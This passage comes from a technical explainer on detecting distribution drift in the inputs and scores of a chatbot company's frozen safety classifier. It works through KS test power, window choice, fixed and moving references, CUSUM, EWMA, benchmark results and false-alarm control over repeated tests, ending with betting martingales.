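Let F be the cumulative curve of the old distribution, H that of the new one, and s the mixing share, the fraction of the test window that is new. The window's expected curve is (1 − s)F + sH, and its distance from the reference is

|(1 − s)F(x) + sH(x) − F(x)| = s × |H(x) − F(x)|.

So if a window of entirely new inputs would show a gap of Δ, a window with share s shows an expected gap of only sΔ. With a very large reference sample, the KS threshold for m inputs is c/√m. The expected gap reaches it when

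m = c² / (s²Δ²).

The number of inputs needed therefore grows as 1/s². For a full gap of 0.5 and the 5% level (c = 1.358), the formula gives these sizes:

| Mixing share | Expected gap | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 740 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 4,600 |

At these sizes the expected gap equals the threshold, so the test detects the shift in roughly half of the windows, or somewhat more. About 1,270 inputs are enough for 80% power at a share of 0.1.

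The same inverse-square rule holds for other statistics. The CvM statistic squares the gaps, so a share of 0.1 cuts its signal to a hundredth, and the test needs a hundred times as many inputs to compensate. MMD² also shrinks with the square of the share. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) gives the same rule for ADWIN, a detector that keeps a window of varying length and drops the older part when its mean differs from that of the newer part. The rule helps explain why Pullu and colleagues detected slow changes in the Trendyol data less often than sudden ones, since the first windows of a slow transition contain few changed rows.

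A small reference sample reduces power further, because lengthening the window doesn't reduce the reference sample's own noise. With 200 reference scores, the threshold cannot fall below 1.358/√200 = 0.096. If the full gap is 0.5, a shift affecting less than 19% of inputs stays under the threshold on average, however long the window. To detect a shift affecting 10% of inputs, the company needs more than 738 reference scores. With 1,000 it would need a window of about 2,800 inputs, and with 10,000 a window of about 800. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for tests on discrete data and concludes that the engineers must enlarge the reference first.

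### Choosing the window length

A longer window reduces noise, but new inputs take longer to fill it. Which effect matters more depends on the speed of the shift.

For a sudden shift with a full gap of 0.5 and a large reference, a short window reaches the threshold sooner than a long one. After k new inputs, a window of length w has a mixing share of k/w and an expected gap of 0.5k/w. This gap reaches the threshold of 1.358/√w when k = 2.72√w, which is about 28 inputs for a window of 100 and 86 for a window of 1,000.

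Now let the shift take 10,000 inputs, with the probability that an input is new rising steadily from 0 to 1. After t inputs, the average share in the window is (t − w/2)/10,000, because the window reflects the state of the stream half a window ago. The expected gap reaches the threshold at

t = w/2 + 27,200/√w.

| Window | Sudden shift | Ramp of 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 inputs | 2,770 inputs |
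| 1,000 | 86 inputs | 1,360 inputs |

On the ramp the order reverses, because the short window can detect the shift only once 27% of its inputs are new, whereas the long one can detect it at 8.6%. For this ramp, the delay is shortest with a window of about 900 inputs. It grows with longer windows, reaching about 1,960 inputs with a window of 5,000. For a ramp ten times as long, the best window would be about 4.6 times as long.

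These are the points at which the average gap crosses the threshold. Actual alarms come earlier or later, and a monitor that tests after every input has many chances to raise one early. Stricter thresholds lengthen the delays. With the Bonferroni correction for 768 coordinates, they become 46 and 144 inputs after a sudden shift and 4,590 and 1,940 on the ramp. A correction for repeated testing would lengthen them further. The same window is still faster for each type of shift.

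Short windows also detect brief disturbances better. If 50 new inputs arrive in a burst and the stream then returns to normal, they make up half of a window of 100 and produce a gap of 0.25, well above the threshold of 0.136 for that window size. In a window of 1,000, they produce a gap of only 0.025, below the threshold of 0.043. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) likewise notes that large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes.

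A two-sample test can miss even a completed shift if the window is too short. In simulations, *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (2026) found that these tests had low detection rates with short windows, particularly in higher dimensions. In one scenario, the rate kept improving up to about 150 observations.

If the engineers can specify the kind of completed shift they want to detect, they can choose the window length by simulation. *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes* (2026) estimates the power of a single window at each candidate length, computes how many windows would give a chosen overall chance of detection, and picks the length that needs the fewest inputs in total. Suppose the goal is a 90% chance of detection. If a window of 50 inputs has 30% power, the test needs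 seven windows, or 350 inputs. If a window of 100 has 70% power, it needs two, or 200 inputs. A single window of 300 almost always detects the shift but uses 300 inputs, so 100 is the best of the three lengths. The calculation treats the windows as independent, so they must not overlap.

A simpler solution is to run two windows, so that the company does not have to guess the speed of the shift. If it tests windows of 100 and 1,000 at the 2.5% level each, c rises only from 1.358 to 1.480, and detection comes only slightly later. The short window crosses the threshold after 30 inputs instead of 28 when the shift is sudden, and the long one crosses it after 1,440 instead of 1,360 on the ramp.

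Average delays can also hide missed shifts. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) gives an example from a predictor of radio interference. In one scenario, the detector found a mild change of load in about half of 100 simulated runs. In the rest, the first alarm came about 5,000 samples later, when a new source of interference joined, so the mean delay would describe neither group.

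### Fixed and moving references

All the calculations above compare the test window with a fixed reference sample. The alternative is a moving reference, made up of the inputs just before the test window. Pullu and colleagues used a fixed reference for the Trendyol table and a moving one for streams from the Harvard Dataverse, a public data archive.

A moving reference needs no stored sample, and it works for sudden shifts. With two adjacent windows of 100, the KS threshold is 0.19. If the full gap is 0.5, the expected gap crosses that threshold after about 39 new inputs. It falls below it again after about 161, because by then the new inputs have entered the reference too. After 200 inputs both windows are entirely new and the test has nothing left to detect. With a fixed reference, the signal lasts until the stream changes back or someone replaces the reference. (Leong, who used a fixed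 one, measured a mean delay of 39.7 prompts with a window of 100.)

On the 10,000-input ramp, two adjacent windows of 100 differ in their mixing share by one percentage point. The expected gap is 0.005 against a threshold of 0.19, so the test almost never raises an alarm except by chance, yet by the end of the ramp the entire distribution has changed. *Precise Change Point Detection using Spectral Drift Detection* (2022) proves a related result for MMD, in which the signal from sliding windows depends on the rate of change. A test against a fixed reference responds instead to how far the stream has moved from that reference.

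Longer windows help because, on a steady ramp, the expected gap is proportional to the distance between the samples' midpoints. Adjacent windows of about 1,140 inputs each would just reach their threshold about 2,280 inputs into the ramp. If the engineers instead lengthen only the reference, comparing the latest 100 inputs with the 4,800 before them, the gap grows from 0.005 to 0.12, just short of the threshold of 0.137.

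### Updating the KS statistic after every input

Testing after every new input is slow if the program sorts both samples each time. *Fast Unsupervised Online Drift Detection Using Incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (dos Reis, Flach and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to update D instead of recomputing it.

When the samples are the same size, a single running difference, G, can replace the two cumulative curves. G is the number of reference scores up to a given point minus the number of new scores up to that point. It is also the height of the walk used earlier to count orderings. D is the largest absolute value of G, divided by the size of one sample.

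For the ten scores in the earlier example, G takes the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and D is 0.6. Suppose 0.25 replaces the new score 0.60 in the window. Removing 0.60 adds 1 to G at every higher score, and inserting 0.25 subtracts 1 from G at 0.25 and every higher score. The values are now 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, and D = 2/5 = 0.4. Every update inserts or removes one score, which changes G by the same constant at all higher scores.

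A sorted list would still need up to N changes for each update, where N is the total number of scores. The algorithm avoids this with a treap, a sorted binary tree that uses random priorities to keep itself shallow. Each node stores a score, the value of G there, and the largest and smallest G in the branch below it. To insert a score, the program

1. splits the tree into lower scores and scores at least as high,
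2. gives the new score the value of G at the highest of the lower scores,
3. adds or subtracts 1 for the new score and the whole upper part, and
4. joins the parts again.

For step 3, the program changes only the top node of a branch and stores the pending change there, then applies it to the nodes below when it next visits them. An update therefore takes time proportional to log N. Reading D takes constant time because the top of the tree holds the largest and smallest G. The program then compares D with the critical value (which the paper mislabels a p-value). If the samples differ in size by a fixed ratio r, each score in the smaller sample counts r times.

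The incremental version took 0.041 seconds to slide two windows of 1,000 observations along streams of 10,000, while the standard test took 5.3 seconds. A version that kept the lists sorted but updated them one element at a time took 0.96 seconds.

However, the published procedure can compute D incorrectly when scores are tied, because it places each arriving score before existing scores of the same value and keeps a separate G for each score. If three reference scores and three new scores are all 0.00, G falls to −3 before returning to 0, so the procedure gives D = 1 when the correct value is 0. This would cause a constant alarm for a safety classifier with rounded scores. Storing unrounded scores, as suggested earlier, or breaking ties at random fixes the problem.

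### Do fixed references help in practice?

dos Reis and colleagues also tested their method on six real datasets, using windows of 100 or 500 inputs and a significance level of 0.001. After each alarm they retrained the classifier on the current window. With a nearest-neighbor classifier, this gave 99.4% of the accuracy of retraining after every input, while requesting 48% of the labels. Most of the savings came from the calmer streams. On hourly bike rentals, where weather and season keep changing, the alarms were so frequent that retraining used 98% of the labels.

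They compared the two kinds of reference using the probabilities from a naive Bayes classifier. The fixed reference led to higher accuracy on five of the six datasets. The clearest case is a stream of five people typing the same password repeatedly, in which the researchers expected slow drift as people got faster. With adjacent windows, the monitor never triggered retraining, and accuracy was 48%, the same as for a classifier that never adapts. With a fixed reference, accuracy was 72%.

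This fits the calculation for the ramp, but accuracy after retraining measures detection only indirectly. A classifier that the researchers retrained at random moments reached 71% accuracy on the same stream. The result shows that some retraining was much better than none, but it is little evidence of whether the alarms came at the right time.

Souza and colleagues ran the incremental KS test on streams with different kinds of shift. One measure of its success is how much it closed the accuracy gap between a classifier that never adapts and one that adapts after every input. It closed 94% to 99% of the gap on three streams with sudden shifts, 92% on one with a gradual shift, and 83% and 85% on two with incremental shifts. The test did best on sudden shifts, as one would expect, but these few streams differ in much more than the speed of the shift. It closed only 83% of the gap on another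 stream, of mosquito measurements, where the age of the insects jumped every few hundred inputs, which may have been too often for the window to hold a single age group.

The program was slow on streams with many features because it runs a separate test on each feature. With 1,024 features, it took almost a second to process each input.

### KSWIN

Raab, Heusinger and Schleif (2020) introduced KSWIN (Kolmogorov-Smirnov Windowing), a widely available detector with a moving reference, in *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams*. KSWIN stores the latest n inputs and compares the newest r with r drawn at random from the n − r older ones. It raises an alarm if D > √(−ln(α)/r).

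The scikit-multiflow documentation for *skmultiflow.drift_detection.KSWIN* gives the defaults n = 100, r = 30 and α = 0.005, which set the threshold at 0.42. KSWIN's threshold formula uses ln(α) where the usual two-sided rule uses ln(α/2), so the large-sample false-alarm rate is about 1% per test, twice the stated level. The exact rate is lower, about 0.65%, because D can take only a few values with 30 scores on each side.

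A threshold of 0.42 is so high that, after a sudden shift with a full gap of 0.5, the expected gap exceeds it only from about the 26th new input to the 41st. The expected gap then falls below the threshold because new inputs have begun to fill the older part of the window. If the full gap is less than 0.42, the expected gap never reaches the threshold, and any alarm depends on chance. On the 10,000-input ramp, the expected gap is 0.0025.

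Raab and colleagues chose r = 30 because they feared that larger samples would make the test too sensitive and cause many false positives. At a fixed significance level, however, a larger sample doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, only the power to detect small shifts, which may be real but unimportant. Raab and colleagues also note that KSWIN can miss recurring shifts. For example, if a stream switches between two distributions every 15 inputs, the newest 30 inputs always contain 15 from each, and the older inputs are also split roughly in half.

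### Adding up small deviations

A test on separate windows carries no evidence over from one window to the next, so ten windows in a row can fall just short of the threshold without raising an alarm. Engineers who monitor factories have long had this problem with Shewhart charts, which in their basic form evaluate each measurement separately. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that this works for large, abrupt shifts but discards useful recent history. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes these charts as insensitive to small shifts in the mean.

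The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence. If p is the old distribution and q the new one, the total after input x is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(q(x)/p(x))).

Inputs that are more likely under q than under p raise the total, and inputs that are more likely under p lower it, but never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a set level.

Suppose the safety classifier normally flags 5% of prompts, and the company wants to detect a rise to 10%. Each flagged prompt adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 to the total, and each unflagged prompt adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054, so it takes about 13 unflagged prompts to cancel one flag. Normally one prompt in 20 is flagged, so the total keeps returning to zero. When one in ten is flagged, the total rises by 0.021 per prompt on average and reaches an alarm level of 5 after about 240 prompts.

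Wei and Xie (2022) explain in *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection* that CUSUM is optimal in a precise sense when both distributions are known. It is less well suited to gradual shifts than its reputation for finding small shifts suggests. In the example, the total does not tend to rise until more than 7.2% of prompts are flagged. If the rate climbs slowly from 5% to 10%, CUSUM gains nothing on average during the first 45% of the climb. A version designed for a rise to 6% would respond earlier but accumulate evidence of a large shift more slowly.

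The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, lets old inputs fade instead:

Z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)Z_{t−1}.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) with λ = 0.05 gives the newest input 5% of the weight, the one before it 4.75%, and so on. The average is about as noisy as a plain mean of 39 inputs. After a sudden shift, the mixing share, which is the weight on inputs that arrived since the shift, is 1 − 0.95^k after k new inputs. It reaches 51% after 14 inputs and 90% after 45. EWMA thus works like a window that drops old inputs gradually, and choosing λ involves the same trade-off as choosing the window length. A small λ suits slow shifts and a large one suits sudden shifts.

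In these simple forms, both methods follow one quantity, such as a mean or a rate, and can miss changes in the rest of the distribution. Wei and Xie combine CUSUM with MMD to cover whole distributions. At each step, their method compares blocks of the latest 2, 3, 4 and so on up to w inputs with blocks from the reference sample, and takes the largest standardized result. Wei and Xie show that w need only grow with the logarithm of the expected run time, the average number of inputs before a false alarm. After a sudden shift, one of the recent blocks contains only new inputs, so its mixing share is 1 and old inputs don't dilute the signal. During a gradual shift, no block contains only new inputs, so the search over block lengths helps less.

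### Benchmarks with sudden and gradual shifts

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) includes KSWIN in a benchmark with 10,000 simulated streams, in which the shift began after 2,500 inputs. In the sudden version, all later inputs came from the new distribution. In the gradual version, half of the next 500 inputs came from the new distribution, and all inputs did after that. The detectors monitored a regression model's errors, so they needed the correct answers. PITMonitor, the paper's own method, tests whether the model's stated uncertainty still fits the outcomes, while HDDM_A and DDM test for a rise in the error rate.

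| Detector | Mean delay, sudden | Mean delay, gradual | Streams with a false alarm before the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSWIN | 16 | 172 | 97% |
| ADWIN | 27 | 27 | 0.9% |
| HDDM_A | 60 | 168 | 6.0% |
| PITMonitor | 77 | 189 | 3.8% |
| DDM | 405 | 666 | 9.2% |

With a mixing share of one half, the inverse-square law predicts that detection takes four times as many inputs as for a sudden shift, or fewer if the transition ends first. HDDM_A and PITMonitor took 2.8 and 2.5 times as many. KSWIN took almost 11 times as many, probably because its reference fills up with half-mixed inputs, which splits the shift into two steps of half the size. But its delays were measured only on the 3% of streams without an earlier false alarm, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform in use.

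ADWIN's testing schedule explains its identical delays. *The Blind Spot Paradox* points out that ADWIN tests only at fixed intervals, typically every 32 inputs. The first test after input 2,500 comes at input 2,528, which matches the delay of 27. Apparently ADWIN usually detected both shifts at that test, so this benchmark can't show whether gradual shifts are harder for it to detect.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted shifts into seven real datasets, with 50 trials for each dataset and type of shift. One type of shift permuted the features, and another removed every input in which one chosen feature was above its median. In gradual shifts, the share of changed inputs rose linearly over 500 to 2,500 inputs. Most of the detectors again monitored a classifier's errors, but ABCD(X) monitored the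 features. The table shows the share of shifts that some of the detectors found.

| Detector | Permuted, sudden | Permuted, gradual | Filtered, sudden | Filtered, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| SEED | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| STEPD | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| ADWIN | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| CUSUM | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| EWMA | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
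| DDM | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that gradual shifts are systematically harder to detect, and most rows of the results support this. DDM is an exception, partly because of the scoring. For a sudden shift, an alarm counted as correct within 500 to 2,500 inputs of the change. For a gradual shift, alarms counted during the transition and for the same period after it ended, so detectors had twice as long. This favors detectors that raise alarms often, such as DDM. At most 8% of its alarms in the gradual trials were correct. On three kinds of synthetic stream, gradual shifts produced higher overall scores than sudden ones in 32 of 36 comparisons, perhaps also because of the scoring.

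A KS test on the inputs should easily detect the filtered shift. Removing the upper half of a continuous feature's values creates a gap of exactly 0.5 between the old and new distribution functions at the old median. With a window of 100, a large fixed reference and a Bonferroni correction for 128 features, the most in any of these datasets, the expected gap would cross the threshold about 42 inputs after the shift. The benchmark did not include a KS test, but ABCD(X), which monitored the features, missed nearly all of these shifts.

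*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten error-based detectors on 16 datasets. The datasets with gradual shifts were mostly among the harder ones, and those with sudden shifts were mostly among the easier ones. The scoring counts an alarm only if it comes within a fixed number of inputs from the start of the shift, so this window can end before a gradual shift has produced much change.

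CUSUM was among the fastest detectors in one benchmark, but Cerqueira and colleagues ranked it from the middle to near the bottom, depending on the shift. The monitored classifier may matter as much as the detector. On one stream with a gradual shift, Iovine and colleagues measured a mean CUSUM delay of 2,858 inputs with one classifier and 841 with another.

These two benchmarks also call for caution when applied to a deployed safety classifier, because their classifiers keep learning from correct labels as the stream goes on. During a gradual shift they can adapt, so the error rate doesn't rise much and the detector has a smaller change to detect. The chatbot company's classifier is frozen, and a test on its inputs or scores does not depend on errors. The 1/s² law still makes gradual shifts slower to detect, but the size of the difference in these benchmarks may not carry over.

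### When the reference absorbs the shift

A fixed reference sample eventually becomes outdated. If the company accepts a change in its traffic, it will want to replace the reference to stop the alarms. But after each replacement, the test can no longer detect the drift that built up since the previous one.

Suppose the engineers use windows of 1,000 inputs and replace the reference every 1,000 inputs with the latest 1,000. On the 10,000-input ramp, the average gap grows to at most 0.05 before the next replacement, so it never reaches the threshold of 0.061, even though the stream changes completely. If they replaced the reference every 2,000 inputs, the gap would reach 0.10 and the test would probably detect the drift.

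One solution is to keep the reference fixed until an alarm, so that small changes can add up until the test detects them. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), which predicts quality in a sintering process, updates its MMD reference only after an alarm has led to retraining.

Replacing the reference in the middle of a shift can still hide the rest of the shift. With two samples of 100 and the 0.001 level that dos Reis and colleagues used, the threshold is 0.276. If the full gap is 0.5, the expected gap crosses the threshold when about 56% of the window is new. If that window becomes the reference, the remaining 44% of the shift produces an expected gap of only 0.22, which is below the threshold for a second alarm. A model trained on the same window would also be fitted to data that were 44% out of date. dos Reis and colleagues chose a strict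 level partly to avoid alarms during such transitions. The company could also wait for a full window of new inputs after the alarm before replacing anything.

An attacker can evade a test that uses a moving reference by changing the inputs slowly enough. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a system that detects attacks on quantum key distribution (a way of sharing encryption keys), therefore uses both a moving and a fixed reference. One set of tests compares recent data with the 48 windows before them, which cancels slow, harmless drift and leaves sudden changes visible. Another set compares recent data with measurements from when the link entered service, and eventually detects attacks that are too slow for the first set. Harmless drift also builds up in the fixed-reference tests, so engineers must set higher alarm thresholds, which gives these tests less power than they would have on a perfectly stable link.

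## False alarms when the test is repeated over time

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm every time it runs. Suppose the chatbot company receives 200 prompts an hour and compares each hour's prompts with its reference sample. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day would be

1 − 0.95^24 = 0.71.

In 30 days the company would run 720 tests and expect 720 × 0.05 = 36 false alarms. This expected number is correct even if the tests are dependent, but the 71% figure requires independence.

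### Overlapping windows and a shared reference

If the company tests after every prompt, it runs 4,800 tests a day, and an average of 240 raise a false alarm. These alarms come in clusters because successive windows overlap almost completely, so an unusual window stays unusual for a while. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022) describe the resulting pattern in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*. A detector with windows of W inputs usually can't raise an alarm before input W. It is disproportionately likely to raise a false one between inputs W and 2W, and less likely after that.

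Hourly windows contain different prompts, but they are all compared with the same reference sample. If the reference scores happen to be a little low, every window looks high by comparison. With 200 scores on each side, the reference contributes half the variance of the gap between a window and the reference, so the gaps for any two windows have a correlation of 0.5. For a test on the mean score, this correlation lowers the chance of a false alarm in the first day from 71% to about 46%, averaged over the reference samples the company might have drawn.

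The company has only one reference sample, though, so any error in it affects every test until the sample is replaced. If the reference mean is exactly right, each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, or about four false alarms in 30 days. If the reference mean is off by two standard errors, the rate is 22%, or about 158 in 30 days. More test data can't fix this. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) shows the same effect for p-values that share one reference sample: their distribution does not converge to the uniform distribution as the number of p-values grows. A larger reference sample does help. With 20,000 scores, the correlation between windows falls to 0.01.

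### Prompts that arrive in sessions

Dependence between tests changes how false alarms cluster, but dependence between prompts is a more serious problem because it makes each test's false-alarm rate differ from its nominal level.

Suppose a window of 200 prompts comes from 40 sessions of five prompts each. Any two prompts from the same session have a 20% chance of getting the same score, and otherwise their scores are independent. The variance of the gap is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what the KS test assumes. With a large reference sample, the test's false-alarm rate at the nominal 5% level is about 26%, and at least one false alarm in a day is almost certain. If all five prompts in a session always get the same score, the rate for a single test is about 84%. A longer window doesn't lower these rates if sessions stay the same length.

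The simplest fix is to treat each session as one unit. The company can shuffle whole sessions, as Roschewitz and colleagues did with mammography exams, or keep one prompt per session, which leaves 40 observations out of 200. Ross (2015), in *Parametric and Nonparametric Sequential Change Detection in R*, recommends modeling the dependence first and then testing the model's residuals or one-step-ahead prediction errors, which are independent if the model is correct. That works for a sensor reading that depends on the previous reading, but a conversation is probably much harder to model.

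The remedies below deal with repeated testing. All of them still need a valid treatment of sessions.

### Dividing the error budget

The Bonferroni correction works over time as it does over coordinates, with α divided by the total number of tests. The table shows how much this raises the KS test's threshold when each sample has 200 scores.

| Tests covered | Level per test | c | KS threshold | Data needed, relative to one test |
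|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.05 | 1.36 | 0.136 | 1 |
| 720 hourly tests of one score | 0.000069 | 2.27 | 0.227 | 2.8 |
| 720 hourly tests of 768 coordinates | 0.00000009 | 2.91 | 0.291 | 4.6 |
| 8,760 hourly tests of 768 coordinates | 0.000000007 | 3.12 | 0.312 | 5.3 |

Correcting for 768 coordinates alone multiplies the amount of data needed by 2.8, and also correcting for a month of hourly tests raises that amount by only another 64%. The p-values become harder to compute, however. A permutation test would need at least 11 million shuffles to reach the level in the third row, so the program has to use the large-sample formula or count the orderings exactly.

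The correction requires a fixed number of tests, but a deployed model has no planned end date. One way around this is to give each later test a smaller share of the budget, such as a level of α/(t(t + 1)) for test number t. These levels add up to α over an endless stream, since 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. For one score tested hourly, the last test of the first year needs 5.9 times the data of a single test, compared with 3.5 times if the company had planned for exactly one year. The data requirement keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the number of tests. Leong mentions this kind of budget as one way to get a guarantee for a whole deployment.

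### Limiting the share of false alarms

A company that investigates every alarm may accept a few false ones if most are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no alarms. Online methods keep this rate below a target as tests arrive one at a time. Foster and Stine published an early method of this kind, alpha-investing, in 2008. Each test uses part of a budget, and each alarm restores some of it.

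A common version of the rule requires that, after every test,

(sum of the levels used so far) ≤ α × (number of alarms so far, or 1 if there are none).

With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the significance levels can total at most 0.1 before the first alarm and at most 2 after 20 alarms. The false discovery rate stays at or below 10% if the p-values are independent and an extra alarm never lowers any later level.

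This rule suits streams with many separate shifts better than a model that runs normally for months. As long as nothing has shifted, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of any false alarm, and the rule has to be as strict as the shrinking budget above. After a lasting shift, the rule can become too lenient. If the shift triggers 100 hourly alarms in a row, they add 10 to the budget, which is enough for 100 later tests at the 10% level, with about ten false alarms expected. Counting the whole episode as one alarm would avoid this.

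Another difficulty is that the shared reference makes the p-values dependent. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) cites a proof by Bates and colleagues that control of the false discovery rate still holds under this kind of dependence. But that proof covers a batch of tests performed together, so the company can't assume it holds for an endless stream.

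### Setting the expected run time

The company can choose how often it will accept a false alarm, instead of bounding the chance of any false alarm, by setting the expected run time, also called the average run length. At 4,800 prompts a day, an expected run time of 10,000 prompts means a false alarm about every two days. To have one every 30 days, the company would need an expected run time of 144,000 prompts.

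This guarantee is weaker than a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, note that a detector with a finite expected run time is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The expected run time can also be long even when early false alarms are common. For example, a detector that raises an alarm immediately half the time and otherwise runs for 20,000 prompts has an expected run time of about 10,000.

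A detector avoids that problem if its chance of a false alarm at each step, given no earlier alarm, stays constant. If that chance is 1/144,000, the probability of a false alarm is 3% in the first day and 63% in the first 30 days.

Ross and Adams built KS and CvM control charts on this principle in 2012. Their charts need no reference sample. After each new observation, the program splits the whole stream at every possible point and compares the part before with the part after. It then standardizes each statistic by its null mean and standard deviation, because a gap of 0.3 is ordinary when one side has five observations but extreme when both have 500. The largest standardized value is the chart's statistic. Simulation gives a separate threshold for each time t, such that

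P(alarm at t, given no earlier alarm) = α,

and the average run length is 1/α. The simulated streams contain the same overlaps as the real one, so the thresholds allow for the dependence between tests. As with the ordinary KS and CvM tests, one set of thresholds works for all continuous data, and Ross includes precomputed tables in the software package. The cost is that the chart searches over every split, which raises the thresholds. It also compares the stream with its own past, so part of a slow drift ends up on both sides of each split.

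Cobb and colleagues extended the idea to a fixed reference sample and to statistics, such as MMD, whose null distribution depends on the data. With N reference inputs and a window of W, their procedure

1. draws N − 2W + 1 reference inputs at random and treats the other 2W − 1 as a short stream,
2. computes the statistic for each of the W windows in that stream,
3. repeats this thousands of times and sets the first threshold so that a share α of the simulated streams exceeds it, and
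4. drops those streams, sets the second threshold from the rest, and continues through all W windows.

Dropping the streams that have already raised an alarm makes the thresholds conditional. The short stream also needs to be separate from the simulated reference, because inputs that appeared in both would make the statistic too small. After W tests, all later tests use the last threshold. This is a close approximation rather than exact, because the results of earlier tests still give a little information about the inputs now in the window.

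In simulations with 1,000 reference inputs and windows of 25, the average run time was within about 1% of the target. Two earlier detectors missed it by about 20% to 25% on average. One of them sets its threshold from a large-sample formula, and its average run time was about 30% too long at a target of 128 inputs and 30% too short at 1,024. Cobb and colleagues found no loss of power from the better calibration. They also ran a test on tissue scans from different hospitals, with 20,000 reference scans, windows of 100 and a target of 5,000. The average run time was 4,949, and the average delay after a switch to a new hospital was 53 scans. Because these are averages over many reference samples, they don't show how far a single monitor's run time can be from its target.

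### When the simulation has no data in the tail

The software library alibi-detect, from the company Seldon, includes an online CvM detector with simulated thresholds. As Seldon's *Online Cramér-von Mises* explains, it assumes a large, fixed reference sample and tests one or more windows after every input. For d features it sets each feature's tail probability to

β = 1 − (1 − 1/ERT)^(1/d),

where ERT is the expected run time. This is the Šidák correction with 1/ERT in place of α. If the features are dependent, the detector runs longer than the target on average, which is safe but costs power. In the extreme case of 768 identical coordinates, a target of 10,000 inputs would become 7.68 million.

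With a target of 10,000 and 768 coordinates, β is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 7.7 million. If the company simulates 10,000 streams, the expected number above the correct threshold is 0.0013, so the simulation cannot locate that threshold. The best the program can do is use roughly the largest simulated value as the threshold. A new statistic exceeds that value with a probability of about one in 10,000, so with 768 independent coordinates the chance of a false alarm at the first test is about 7% instead of 0.01%.

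Seldon recommends that the number of simulations be at least ten times the expected run time. That is sensible for one feature, but 100,000 streams are far too few here. The company would need 77 million to have even ten streams above the threshold. Reducing the embedding to 32 components lowers this to 3.2 million, and a single MMD statistic for the whole embedding needs only 100,000.

### Betting against the null

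An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the test runs. It is usually built as a betting game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each new observation, bets that the stream has shifted. If nothing has shifted, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to gain, so a large increase in wealth is evidence of a shift.

In *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2021) pair each new input with a fresh reference input. Suppose a gambler suspects from earlier pairs that new scores are above 0.3 more often than reference scores, and bets half the current wealth on each pair. The wealth rises by 50% if only the new score is above 0.3, halves if only the reference score is, and otherwise stays the same.

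| Pair | New score | Reference score | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 2.53 |

If both scores come from the same distribution, whatever it is, a gain and a loss are equally likely, so the expected wealth after each pair equals the wealth before it. A process with this property is a martingale.

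The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens without a shift is at most α. This holds because the game is fair, so a gambler who stops on reaching 20 still has an expected wealth of at most 1. If the gambler reaches 20 with probability p, the expected wealth is at least 20p, so p can't exceed 1/20. The company can therefore check the wealth after every pair, forever, without further correction.

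Now suppose 25% of reference scores and 75% of new scores are above 0.3. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by 0.185 per pair on average, so it takes about 16 pairs to reach the required ln 20 = 3.0.

In practice the gambler has to learn both the cutoff and the stake from earlier pairs. In the general method of Shekhar and Ramdas, the gambler picks a function g with values between −1/2 and 1/2 and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(g(new) − g(reference)). Functions that jump at a single cutoff give a betting version of the KS test, and smooth functions from a kernel give a version of MMD. Any way of choosing g and λ from past pairs keeps the false-alarm guarantee, and a bad choice reduces only the test's power.

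Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, derives the fastest possible growth of the gambler's log wealth. Per pair, it equals twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. In the example this is 0.26, so the best gambler would need about 11 pairs instead of 16. With many reference scores for each new one, the growth per new prompt rises toward 0.55, and five or six new prompts would be enough. These counts are ln 20 divided by the average growth, so they leave out random variation and the extra data needed to learn how to bet.

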